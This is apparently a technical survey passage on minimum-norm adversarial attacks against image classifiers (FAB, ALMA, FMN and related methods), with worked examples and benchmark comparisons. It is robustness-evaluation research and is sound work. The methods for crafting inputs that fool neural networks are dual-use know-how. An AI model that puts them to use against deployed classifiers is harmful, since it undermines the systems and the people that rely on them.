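FAB starts from x = (0.5, 0.5). In the first iteration, it finds the boundary at a distance of 0.2 from x and, with η = 1.05, moves to a distance of 0.21. The network misclassifies this point, so FAB saves it and moves back to a distance of 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.189.

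In the second iteration, the boundary is 0.011 away from the current point and 0.2 away from the original image, so α = 0.011/0.211 ≈ 0.052. The extrapolated step from the current point ends at 0.2006, and the one from the original image ends at 0.21. Their weighted average, about 0.201, is the new best. Later iterations settle at about 0.2017 and don't improve on it. DDN needed 34 steps to reach a similar distance in the same example, but the comparison favours FAB because the margin is linear, which makes FAB's estimate of the distance exact.

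After the last iteration, FAB runs a short search on the line between its best adversarial example and the original image. It assumes that the gap between the two scores changes linearly along this line, and computes where it should be zero. In the example the margin is 1 at the original image and −0.0052 at the best point. FAB should therefore go back by 0.0052/1.0052 of the way, which leads to exactly 0.2. On a real network the estimate is a little off, so FAB checks the class at the new point, replaces the endpoint on the same side of the boundary, and repeats. Croce and Hein use three such steps, at a cost of three forward passes. (Their printed formula adds the two score gaps in the denominator where it should subtract them. Taken literally, it would move the point away from the original image.)

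These steps are deterministic, so repeating the attack only helps if it starts from a different point. A restart begins at a random point whose distance from x is half the norm of the best perturbation so far, which would be about 0.1 in the example. If the attack has not yet found an adversarial example, the distance is half of a preset radius.

### Scale invariance and gradient masking

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change FAB's result. Either constant cancels in the distance estimate and leaves the hyperplane unchanged, and the later steps use only positions and distances. These changes don't affect DeepFool's steps either.

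This protects FAB from the gradient masking that very large scores cause in the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein tested FAB on a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% of the images correctly classified. When Croce and Hein divided the scores by a million, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

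The protection does not extend to networks whose gradients point in useless directions. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) includes a version of FAB in AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, and reports results for each attack separately. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB found no adversarial examples and left robust accuracy at 79.28%, the same as the accuracy on unmodified images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. On another network, FAB left robust accuracy at 58.13%, while a variant of PGD lowered it to 0.53%. The first paper's claim that FAB does not suffer from gradient masking is therefore too strong.

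FAB is also a poor choice for networks with random components, because it returns points on or very close to the boundary, where a small random change in the scores is often enough to restore the correct class. Any attack that finds the smallest perturbation has this problem.

### Cost and the targeted version

Each iteration uses a forward pass and a backward pass to compute the hyperplanes, then a second forward pass to check the class of the new point. Croce and Hein count 303 passes for a run of 100 iterations, including the final search.

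This count treats the gradients of all classes as a single backward pass, but FAB needs a separate gradient for every class to find the closest hyperplane. With ten classes, computing them one at a time would take ten backward passes, so an iteration would take twelve passes instead of three. This is probably one reason FAB took three times as long per query as DDN in Pintor and colleagues' comparison on MNIST. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the gradients for one Inception V3 input would be 268 million numbers, which take up more than a gigabyte of memory.

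The targeted version avoids this by choosing one wrong class in advance as the target. It projects only onto the approximate boundary between the true class and the target, so it needs the gradient of only one score difference, regardless of the number of classes. Each run uses a different target, starting with the wrong class that has the highest score at the original image. The target is used only to choose the hyperplane, and any misclassification counts as a success.

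AutoAttack uses the targeted version of FAB with nine targets and 100 iterations for each, or about 2,700 passes per image. Croce and Hein compared it with the untargeted version, run with five restarts. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 networks, although the difference was below one percentage point on 22 of them and 4.7 points at most. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on eight of nine networks. They still chose the targeted version because it can run on datasets with many classes and because Square Attack was stronger than both on MNIST.

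They also wanted the ensemble's attacks to work in different ways, so that one might succeed where another fails. Targeted FAB was slightly weaker than a targeted variant of PGD with a scale-invariant loss on most CIFAR-10 networks, but on five it gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four attacks.

### Results by norm

In the original paper, Croce and Hein attacked nine networks, three for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. For each dataset, one network was trained normally, one against ℓ∞ perturbations and one against ℓ2 perturbations. They measured robust accuracy at five radii per network and norm, on the first 500 or 1,000 test images. They ran FAB for 100 iterations and PGD for 150, which by their count takes the same number of passes. They also tuned PGD's step size for each norm.

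The table shows robust accuracy averaged over the six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and all five radii. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The penalty attack is Carlini and Wagner's for ℓ2 and the elastic-net attack, a variant that favours sparse changes, for ℓ1. The last column gives DeepFool for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and its sparse variant, SparseFool, for ℓ1.

| Norm | FAB, 10 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts | Penalty attack | DeepFool or SparseFool |
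|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 46.2% | 45.5% | 46.1% | – | 58.8% |
| ℓ2 | 36.4% | 35.6% | 44.9% | 45.1% | 56.1% |
| ℓ1 | 33.3% | 29.5% | 49.5% | 35.8% | 64.5% |

In ℓ∞, FAB and PGD perform almost equally well on average, but each beats the other by a wide margin in some cases. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, a single run of FAB lowered robust accuracy at radius 8/255 to 23.8%, while PGD reached only 29.6% with 100 restarts. On the MNIST network, also trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, PGD lowered robust accuracy at radius 0.325 to 64.7%, compared with 81.3% for FAB, both with 100 restarts.

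The ℓ2 results look far more one-sided, mainly because of that same MNIST network. At an ℓ2 radius of 2, Carlini and Wagner's attack left its robust accuracy at 64.4% and PGD at 57.8%, while FAB reduced it to 0.2%. FAB's perturbations on this network had a mean norm of 1.12, compared with 1.76 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Without this network, the averages in the table would be 39.6% for FAB with 100 restarts and 40.9% for Carlini and Wagner. On the other five networks, FAB's mean norms were at most 5% smaller than theirs and never larger. The attack with ℓ2 results closest to FAB's was an earlier one by Croce, Hein and a colleague that searches the linear regions of ReLU networks. It averaged 37.0% on all six networks, but required too much computation for larger ones.

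FAB's lead in ℓ1 depends on the same network and on restarts. Without that network, FAB averages 32.1% with 100 restarts and 33.8% with ten, while the elastic-net attack averages 32.6%. On the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness, the elastic-net attack found slightly smaller perturbations than FAB (means of 5.79 and 7.94, compared with 6.03 and 8.05). On the MNIST network, robust accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 5 was 78.3% after one run of FAB, 39.4% after ten and 17.6% after 100. But in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 100 restarts rarely lowered robust accuracy by more than one point.

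On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in ℓ∞ (26.9% against 27.8%) and ℓ2 (31.8% against 33.2%), with ten restarts for both attacks. FAB was stronger in ℓ1 with five restarts (38.1% against 40.6%). These experiments left out the penalty attacks because their code was incompatible with the networks, so the results show little about how FAB compares with other accurate minimum-norm attacks on large images.

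With 100 restarts, FAB was slower than Carlini and Wagner's attack. For 1,000 images, it took 1,613 seconds on MNIST and 12,093 on CIFAR-10, compared with 944 and 3,691 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. With ten restarts, FAB took 161 and 1,209 seconds and still gave a lower average robust accuracy than the penalty attacks in both ℓ2 and ℓ1. PGD took 31,900 seconds on CIFAR-10 for its five ℓ∞ or ℓ2 runs, one per radius, though Croce and Hein note that PGD could save time by skipping images on which it had already succeeded at a smaller radius.

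They also measured which of FAB's additions to DeepFool matter, using ℓ∞ attacks on the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Adding only the projection of the original image (α_max = 0.1, without the backward step) made the attack stronger than DeepFool. Keeping the backward step but setting α_max to 0 made the attack weaker than full FAB with the same number of restarts. At radius 0.35, DeepFool left robust accuracy at 89.8%, one run of full FAB lowered it to 48.7%, and 100 restarts lowered it to 23.8%. They tested the additions separately on only this network and norm, so the relative importance of each addition may differ elsewhere.

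### Two other attacks that follow the boundary

FAB starts at the original image, whereas the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) took the closest such image in the dataset and used binary search to find the boundary between it and the original. Each step then solves a small optimisation problem to get as close as possible to the original image while staying in the box and on the linear approximation of the boundary, and moving no further than a set limit. This limit defines the trust region, within which the attack relies on the approximation. The limit is the attack's main setting, and changing it a hundredfold in either direction made the results less than 15% worse. The attack works for ℓ0 as well as the three norms that FAB covers. Brendel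 and colleagues argue that staying near the boundary makes the attack more reliable, because gradients far from it are more likely to be masked. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the attack's perturbations had a median ℓ2 norm of 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, after all three had been tuned.

Boundary projection, the ℓ2 attack by Zhang and colleagues, has two stages. In the first, it takes gradient steps of increasing length until the network misclassifies the image. In the second, whenever the current image is misclassified, it moves at right angles to the gradient, which shortens the perturbation while leaving the loss roughly the same. In the two-pixel example, a step from δ = (0.3, 0) that aims for a 10% shorter perturbation leads to (0.266, 0.045), and the margin stays at −0.2. If a step crosses back into the true class,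 the next step follows the gradient out again and lets the norm grow slightly. The permitted changes in norm shrink towards zero over the run, so the attack does not keep oscillating as DDN does. With 20 gradients, boundary projection reached a mean norm of 0.35 on ImageNet, below DDN's 0.43 with 100.

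## 2020: learning the penalty weight during the attack with an augmented Lagrangian (ALMA)

DDN and FAB avoid the penalty weight by relying on the geometry of particular norms. In 2020, Rony and colleagues introduced the augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attacks (ALMA), which returns to Carlini and Wagner's sum of a distance and a weighted penalty but adjusts the weight after every gradient step. A single run of 100 to 1,000 steps therefore replaces the repeated runs that Carlini and Wagner used to search for the weight. The distance can be any function with a useful gradient, including measures of how different two images look to a person.

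### The correct weight is a multiplier

A constrained optimisation problem has an objective, which is the quantity to minimise, and constraints that the solution must satisfy. Here the objective is the distance and the constraint is L ≤ 0. (A misclassification needs L slightly below zero, but the limiting distance is the same.) The Lagrangian combines the two into one function by adding the constraint times a weight μ, the multiplier. For the two-pixel classifier and the squared ℓ2 distance, it is

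δ₁² + δ₂² + μ(1 − 4δ₁ − 3δ₂).

At its minimum both derivatives are zero, so δ₁ = 2μ and δ₂ = 1.5μ. The point lies on the boundary if 4δ₁ + 3δ₂ = 1. Substituting for δ₁ and δ₂ gives 12.5μ = 1, so μ = 0.08 and δ = (0.16, 0.12), the known solution.

The survey *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Under mild assumptions, every local minimum has a multiplier μ for which the Lagrangian's derivatives are zero, the constraint holds, μ is not negative, and μ times the constraint function is zero. On a real network, a point that meets these conditions may not be the smallest perturbation, because every local minimum can meet them.

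The multiplier measures how much distance the attack must add per unit of further decrease in the margin. Pushing L from 0 to −0.01 raises the squared distance from 0.04 to about 0.0408, or 0.08 per unit of margin. The same value is the threshold weight for Carlini and Wagner's penalty in this example. The multiplier depends on the distance measure as well as the network, and would be 0.2 for the unsquared ℓ2 norm and 0.25 for ℓ1.

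### How an augmented Lagrangian finds it

One way to avoid guessing μ is to penalise the squared violation instead, by minimising ‖δ‖² + (ρ/2) · max(L, 0)², where ρ is called the penalty parameter. In the example, the minimum lies at a distance of 5ρ/(2 + 25ρ), which is 0.185 for ρ = 1 and 0.1998 for ρ = 100, but never reaches 0.2 for any ρ. A large ρ also makes the function hard to minimise. At ρ = 100, the function curves 1,251 times as sharply across the boundary as along it, so gradient descent needs very small steps.

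In the 1960s, Hestenes and Powell combined the penalty with a multiplier, and Rockafellar extended the method to inequality constraints. The resulting augmented Lagrangian is

‖δ‖² + (max(0, μ + ρL)² − μ²) / (2ρ).

Deng and colleagues describe this as a penalty with a shifted starting point. It begins at L = −μ/ρ instead of zero. With μ = 0.08 and ρ = 1, it begins at a margin of −0.08, just far enough past the boundary to put the minimum exactly on the boundary.

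The method has two nested loops. The inner loop minimises the function over δ while μ and ρ stay fixed. The outer loop then replaces μ with the derivative of the penalty with respect to L, which is max(0, μ + ρL), and starts the inner loop again from the latest δ. If the constraint is still violated, μ rises, and if there is room to spare, it falls. Starting from μ = 0, with ρ = 1 throughout, the example goes as follows:

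| Outer round | μ during the round | Distance reached | Remaining margin | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1852 | 0.0741 | 0.0741 |
| 2 | 0.0741 | 0.1989 | 0.0055 | 0.0796 |
| 3 | 0.0796 | 0.1999 | 0.0004 | 0.07997 |

The error in μ shrinks by a factor of 13.5 per round without any increase in ρ. Harder problems may require a larger ρ, so the outer loop multiplies it by a constant, typically between 2 and 100, whenever a round does not reduce the violation enough.

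Other penalty functions P(L, ρ, μ) can replace the squared one. Birgin, Castillo and Martínez (2004), in *Numerical comparison of Augmented Lagrangian algorithms for nonconvex problems*, tested 65 variants and set out what such a function should satisfy. Its derivative with respect to L must

- never be negative,
- equal μ when L is zero,
- grow without limit as ρ increases, if the constraint is violated,
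- approach zero as ρ increases, if the constraint holds with room to spare.

The condition at L = 0 ensures that the update leaves a correct multiplier unchanged. Birgin and colleagues proved convergence without it, using the other three conditions to show that any point the method converges to either meets the KKT conditions or is degenerate, which roughly means that the constraints' gradients give no direction that reduces the violation.

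### One loop instead of two

Rony and colleagues found the standard augmented Lagrangian method uncompetitive as an attack. Each step of the outer loop runs a separate optimisation in the inner loop, which makes the method slow compared with a typical attack of a few hundred iterations. The inner loop also needs a rule for when to stop, which is hard to design and makes the total number of steps unpredictable.

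ALMA therefore merges the loops. In each iteration, it computes the scores, updates μ, takes one gradient step on the distance plus the penalty, and clips the image to the box. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass. At the end, ALMA returns the closest misclassified image it visited.

Merging the loops does not change the solution the attack aims for. The derivative of the penalty equals μ only at the boundary, so μ stops changing only there. If δ has also stopped changing, the gradients of the distance and the penalty cancel, and the KKT conditions hold. However, Birgin and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that each inner run reaches a set tolerance, so it does not cover ALMA.

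The merged updates made μ unstable. In the standard method, δ has a whole inner run to respond before μ changes again. In ALMA, μ can rise at every step for as long as the image stays correctly classified. It then overshoots, the penalty outweighs the distance, and the perturbation grows. Rony and colleagues smooth the sequence with an exponential moving average. If μ̂ is the value from the standard update, the new multiplier is

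αμ + (1 − α)μ̂.

On one MNIST image, the final perturbation had norm 1.71 with averaging (α = 0.9) and 2.13 without it. μ spiked repeatedly without averaging, but with averaging it had one small spike and then settled. This comparison illustrates the problem, but one image is too few to measure the average benefit. The main experiments used α = 0.5 for runs of 100 steps and 0.9 for runs of 1,000, since heavy smoothing slows the adjustment too much in a short run.

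ALMA also keeps μ between 10⁻⁶ and 10¹², for numerical stability. The range is wide enough to cover very different networks and distances.

The penalty parameter ρ starts at 1. Every ten iterations, ALMA multiplies it by 1.2 if the attack has not yet found a misclassified image and the constraint value has fallen by less than 5% since the last check. This factor is smaller than usual, but ALMA can apply it far more often. In a run of 100 steps, ρ can reach at most about six times its starting value.

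### A constraint that ignores the scale of the scores

The plain logit margin grows with the scores, so rescaling the network's scores would change the correct multiplier. ALMA instead uses a modified Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR⁺), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, DLR⁺ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if all the scores are multiplied by 1,000.

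Croce and Hein designed the original ratio for a PGD variant in AutoAttack, and ALMA flips its sign to get DLR⁺. DLR⁺ is negative exactly when the network misclassifies the input, and it never exceeds 1. It is defined only for problems with at least three classes.

Targeted attacks need a different constraint, because a negative DLR⁺ means only that the prediction is wrong. The targeted version subtracts the target's score from the highest other score, so it is negative only when the network predicts the target. It divides this difference by the highest score minus the average of the third and fourth highest scores.

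### The penalty function and the step size

For the penalty, Rony and colleagues chose a function called P₂. If y is the value of the constraint,

P₂ = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 when y ≥ 0, and μy/(1 − ρy) when y < 0.

In a comparison by Birgin and colleagues, P₂ was the second most robust penalty, after the squared penalty. But ALMA needs a penalty that changes μ quickly, and P₂ has the steeper derivative for violated constraints. Suppose y and ρ both stay at 1, with α = 0.9. After 20 steps, the squared penalty raises μ from 1 to 3, whereas P₂ raises it to about 48, because each increase is roughly proportional to μ. With the squared penalty, the attack would more often have to raise ρ to find any misclassified image, and Rony and colleagues report that a higher ρ generally leads to a larger final perturbation.

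The same calculation shows why P₂ needs the moving average. With α = 0.9, five steps at y = 1 take μ from 1 to 2.9, but without the average they would take it to about 304.

The step size has to suit the distance measure, since typical distances range from about 0.00001 under one measure to more than 10 under another. ALMA sets the initial step size separately for each image. It computes the gradient of DLR⁺ at the original image and searches for the step size that produces a distance of exactly ε. This search evaluates only the distance, so it needs no further passes through the attacked network. The user chooses ε once for each distance measure, and a tenth of the expected final distance usually works well. ε was 0.1 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1.

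The step size stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then decays exponentially to a hundredth of its initial value at the last iteration. The steps use momentum and RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared values. RMSProp normally starts this average at zero, which would make the first step very large, so ALMA starts it at one.

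Apart from α and ε, all settings are the same for every distance, dataset and network.

Two earlier attacks split the perturbation into two copies, one for the distance and one for the penalty, and used multipliers to force the copies to match. They still relied on Carlini and Wagner's penalty for misclassification. ALMA applies the multiplier directly to the misclassification constraint. In 2021, primal-dual attacks extended this idea by treating the choice of μ as the move of a second player.

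### Which distances it can use

Because ALMA only needs the distance and its gradient, changing the distance means replacing one function and choosing a new ε. Rony and colleagues tested five distances. Besides ℓ1 and ℓ2, they used three measures of visual difference:

- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. ALMA minimises 1 − SSIM, averaged over the colour channels.
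- CIEDE2000 is a formula for the perceived difference between two colours, widely used to check displays and printed material. A value below 1 is imperceptible, and a value above 2 is visible at a glance. ALMA accumulates the differences over all pixels, so these thresholds do not apply directly to its results.
- LPIPS passes both images through a second neural network, here AlexNet, and measures the distance between the features it computes. It agrees with human judgement better than SSIM does.

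ℓ0 and ℓ∞ are missing, and both would cause trouble for a method that follows the gradient of the distance. ℓ0 changes only when an entry reaches or leaves exactly zero, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. The gradient of ℓ∞ is nonzero only for the entry with the largest change. At δ = (0.15, 0.14) it is (1, 0), so a step that reduces the distance shrinks the first pixel and ignores the second. In an ℓ∞ perturbation of a real image, thousands of entries may be close to the maximum, and each step would shrink only one or a few of them. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, later replaced this gradient step with a proximal operator to make an ℓ∞ version, for networks that label every pixel.

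### Results for ℓ2 and ℓ1

Rony and colleagues attacked four networks on the whole MNIST test set, three on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and three on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each group included a normally trained network and several trained for robustness. For each dataset, the table gives the geometric mean of the networks' median distances. Failed attacks count as infinitely distant, so an attack that fails on more than half the images has no finite median for that network. The comparison includes the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021.

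| Norm | Attack | Forward / backward passes on CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 78,081 / 78,079 | – | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | FAB, 1,000 | 2,001 / 10,000 | 1.77 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| ℓ2 | FMN, 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1.77 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| ℓ2 | PGD variant with binary search | 5,345 / 5,321 | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
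| ℓ2 | ALMA, 100 | 100 / 100 | 2.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ℓ2 | ALMA, 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| ℓ1 | Elastic-net, 9 × 1,000 | 4,284 / 2,146 | 19.19 | 5.44 | 12.83 |
| ℓ1 | FAB, 1,000 | 2,001 / 10,000 | 24.21 | 3.78 | 8.88 |
| ℓ1 | FMN, 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 7.34 | 3.54 | 7.58 |
| ℓ1 | ALMA, 100 | 100 / 100 | 11.45 | 4.31 | 19.79 |
| ℓ1 | ALMA, 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 7.16 | 3.69 | 12.10 |

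With 1,000 steps, ALMA was the only attack in the table that succeeded on every image in all of these tests. In ℓ2, it matched or nearly matched the best median on each dataset. The PGD variant, turned into a minimum-norm attack by running it repeatedly at different radii, was slightly better on ImageNet and equal on CIFAR-10, but took more than five times as many passes.

The results on MNIST differed greatly between networks, which the combined figures don't show. On a network trained for ℓ∞ robustness with a method called TRADES, ALMA's median ℓ2 norm was 1.55, compared with 1.74 for FAB and 1.91 for DDN. ALMA reached 1.74 even with 100 steps. On the network with provable robustness, where DDN did best, ALMA's median was 1.26. After only 100 steps, ALMA's median there was 4.96, compared with 1.46 for DDN.

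In ℓ1, ALMA did best on the networks where other attacks did poorly. On the TRADES network its median norm was 5.32, compared with 8.28 for FMN, 12.15 for the elastic-net attack and 32.37 for FAB. On the provably robust network, FMN had a lower median than ALMA (3.50 against 5.65) but failed on 12% of the images.

ALMA's worst results were in ℓ1 on ImageNet, where its combined median was 60% larger than FMN's. FMN and FAB succeeded on fewer images (94% and 89%), as Rony and colleagues point out, but this does not explain why they found smaller perturbations, because the median counts failures as infinite and so failures can only raise it. On the ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the elastic-net attack also succeeded on every image and had a median of 6.29, compared with 10.33 for ALMA.

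A possible cause is the ℓ1 norm's corner at zero. An entry's ℓ1 gradient has size 1 however small its change is, so a gradient step tends to overshoot zero. Many entries that should be unchanged may therefore keep a tiny change. If 100,000 entries of an ImageNet image each kept a change of 0.0001, they would add 10 to the ℓ1 norm. By contrast, FMN's ℓ1 projection sets small changes to exactly zero.

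The Brendel–Bethge attack is absent from the comparison because its official code kept crashing. In the runs that finished, its medians were worse than FAB's.

### Results for perceptual distances

Few attacks existed for the other distances. Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with PerC-AL, an attack for CIEDE2000, and with LPA, a fixed-budget attack for LPIPS, using a binary search to set LPA's budget. They also adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to each distance and ran it for nine rounds of 1,000 steps. The table shows combined medians, with LPIPS values multiplied by 100.

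| Distance | Dataset | ALMA, 100 | ALMA, 1,000 | Adapted Carlini–Wagner | PerC-AL or LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIEDE2000 | CIFAR-10 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 2.72 |
| CIEDE2000 | ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 3.42 |
| LPIPS | CIFAR-10 | 2.47 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 5.39 |
| LPIPS | ImageNet | 1.59 | 1.13 | 2.07 | 5.79 |

The 1,000-step run of ALMA had a lower median CIEDE2000 distance than the adapted penalty attack on all six networks, and it used 2,000 passes instead of 11,000 to 13,500. The comparison with PerC-AL is weak evidence about the method itself, because PerC-AL's code contained errors that gave wrong colour differences and gradients.

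For LPIPS, the averages make ALMA look better than it was on most of the networks. It did far better on the two normally trained networks (0.24 against 2.39 on ImageNet), but the penalty attack found smaller perturbations on all four networks trained for robustness. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the penalty attack's median was 0.64, compared with 1.82 for ALMA. The penalty attack took five to seven times as many passes on average. These counts include only passes through the attacked network, not through AlexNet, which also runs at every LPIPS step.

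Rony and colleagues knew of no other gradient-based attack for SSIM, so they had nothing to compare those results with. On CIFAR-10, median values of 1 − SSIM were between 0.00001 and 0.00028 after 1,000 steps, and two to four times as large after 100 steps.

Short runs also worsen ALMA's results more than DDN's. On CIFAR-10, ALMA's combined LPIPS median was four times as large after 100 steps as after 1,000, whereas DDN's ℓ2 median was only 2% larger. ALMA starts from μ = 1 for every image, and a short run leaves little time to correct it. Rony and colleagues advise against fewer than 100 steps.

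### General-purpose solvers

If any distance is allowed, an attacker could also give the whole problem to an existing constrained-optimisation solver. Two well-known solvers, Ipopt and Knitro, assume that the objective and constraints have continuous derivatives. ReLU networks and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms do not, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. They instead used PyGRANSO, which requires derivatives only almost everywhere. *NCVX* (2022) lists the search for the smallest perturbation among its applications.

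At each iteration, PyGRANSO solves a small quadratic problem to find a direction, then searches along it for a suitable step. It stops when both the constraint violation and an estimate of the distance from a stationary point fall below a chosen tolerance. The user can therefore see whether a run has converged, which ALMA's fixed number of steps does not show. But the tolerance also allows small violations. It was 0.01 in the timing tests, so the solver could accept a point that the network still classified correctly by a very small margin.

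Applied directly, the solver was slow, partly because every entry of the image has its own box constraints. Liang and colleagues combined these into a single constraint by measuring how far each entry leaves the box and requiring the Euclidean length of those amounts to be zero. They also rewrote the ℓ∞ problem to minimise a number t while keeping every entry's change between −t and t, which avoids a gradient that affects only one entry. For each image, they made ten short runs from random starting points and continued the best for up to 4,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes.

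They compared the result with FAB on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The median ℓ1 distance fell from 10.50 to 7.29, while the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results were nearly equal (0.88 against 0.90, and 0.0252 against 0.0245). On ImageNet-100, the solver's mean distance was 6% smaller in ℓ1 and about the same in the other norms. The solver was also faster on average than FAB with five restarts, except in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. These tests did not include ALMA, so they do not show which of the two general methods finds smaller perturbations.

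The solver also handled LPIPS and norms that the specialised attacks do not cover, such as ℓ1.5 and ℓ8. An earlier paper, *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022), had applied it to the fixed-budget problem. With an LPIPS budget of 0.5 on ImageNet-100, the solver succeeded on every image, while LPA succeeded on 97%. The 2023 experiments showed that this budget was far too large, because the smallest perturbations the solver found were well below 0.5 on all 85 images tested.

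Liang and colleagues had no other attack to compare with for ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, so they checked the distances by running the solver again with a fixed budget. If the distances were minimal, an attack limited to 80% of each one would fail. It succeeded on 1.7% of the images in ℓ1.5 and 6.7% in ℓ8, so for those images the first distance was at least 25% too large. At 120% of each distance, the attack should always succeed because the solver had already found a perturbation within that budget, but in ℓ1.5 it failed on 13% of the images.

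## 2021: one adaptive radius for four norms with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN)

ALMA can minimise many distances, but it has no version for ℓ0 or ℓ∞, and its ℓ1 perturbations on ImageNet were larger than necessary. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, handles ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with one algorithm. Like DDN, it shrinks a radius after a misclassification and grows it otherwise, but in FMN the radius is an upper limit on the size of the perturbation rather than its exact size. FMN sets the first radius using the kind of distance estimate that FAB uses.

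### The radius step and the perturbation step

FMN normally starts at the original image, with δ = 0, and then alternates between adjusting the radius and adjusting the perturbation.

The rule for the radius changes once the attack has found a misclassified image. Until then, the radius is

ε = ‖δ‖p + L / ‖∇L‖q,

which is the current size of the perturbation plus the estimated distance still to go. FAB estimates the distance to the boundary with every wrong class. FMN does so only for the wrong class with the highest score, so it needs just one gradient.

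After the first success, FMN multiplies the radius ε by 1 + γ whenever the network classifies the current image correctly. When the network misclassifies the image, the new radius is either (1 − γ)ε or the norm of the best perturbation so far, whichever is smaller. The norm can be much smaller because a perturbation doesn't have to use the full radius. For example, if the radius is 0.3 and a perturbation of norm 0.22 causes a misclassification, the next radius is 0.22, whereas a 5% reduction would give 0.285.

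In the perturbation step, FMN scales the gradient of L to Euclidean length 1 and moves δ a distance α in the opposite direction. It then projects δ onto the ball of perturbations whose ℓp norm is at most ε and clips the image to the box. Clipping never lengthens the perturbation, because the original image is already inside the box.

Both γ and α decay along half a cosine wave. Pintor and colleagues started γ at 0.05 or 0.3 and ended it at 0.0001. When γ starts at 0.05, it falls to about 0.0013 with a tenth of the run left. The radius then changes by about 0.13% per step, while DDN's radius still changes by 5% per step at the end of its run.

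Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as DDN.

### Four projections

Only the projection and the dual norm change with the norm. The table shows each projection and applies it to the two-pixel classifier with L = 1 − 4δ₁ − 3δ₂. From the original image, an unprojected step with α = 1 gives δ = (0.8, 0.6). The distance can't be estimated for ℓ0 because it has no dual norm, so the ℓ0 example uses a radius of one entry.

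| Norm | First radius | Projection | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1/5 = 0.2 | Scale δ down to length ε if it is longer | (0.16, 0.12) | 0 |
| ℓ∞ | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | Limit every entry to the range from −ε to ε | (1/7, 1/7) | 0 |
| ℓ1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | Shrink all entries by the same amount, stopping at zero, until their sizes add up to ε | (0.225, 0.025) | 0.025 |
| ℓ0 | 1 entry | Keep the ε largest changes and set the rest to zero | (0.8, 0), clipped to (0.5, 0) | −1 |

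In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, one step reaches the closest point on the boundary. The margin there is exactly zero, which does not yet count as a misclassification, and the next estimate adds nothing to the radius. In exact arithmetic, the attack would stay there. An exact tie is unlikely on a real network, where the boundary curves and the computer rounds its results.

The ℓ1 run needs a second step. Its radius of 0.25 is correct, but part of the change is still in the second pixel, so the image falls just short of the boundary. The next radius is 0.25 + 0.025/4 = 0.25625. The second step, again with α close to 1, puts the whole change in the first pixel and gives (0.25625, 0), with a margin of −0.025. The network now misclassifies the image, and the radius starts to alternate. With γ = 0.05, it falls to 0.2434, which is too small, and then rises to 0.2556, which gives a slightly better solution than 0.25625.

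A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so a step of Euclidean length 1 that changes them all equally moves each by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried larger starting values for the step length α in ℓ∞ (10, 100 and 1,000) than in the other norms (1, 5 and 10).

### What changed from DDN

Pintor and colleagues list five differences from the attack of Rony and colleagues:

| | DDN | FMN |
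|---|---|---|
| Size of the perturbation | Exactly ε, before clipping | At most ε |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Logit margin |
| First radius | Set by the user | Estimated from the margin and its gradient |
| γ | Constant | Decays during the run |
| Starting point | Original image | Original image or a misclassified one |

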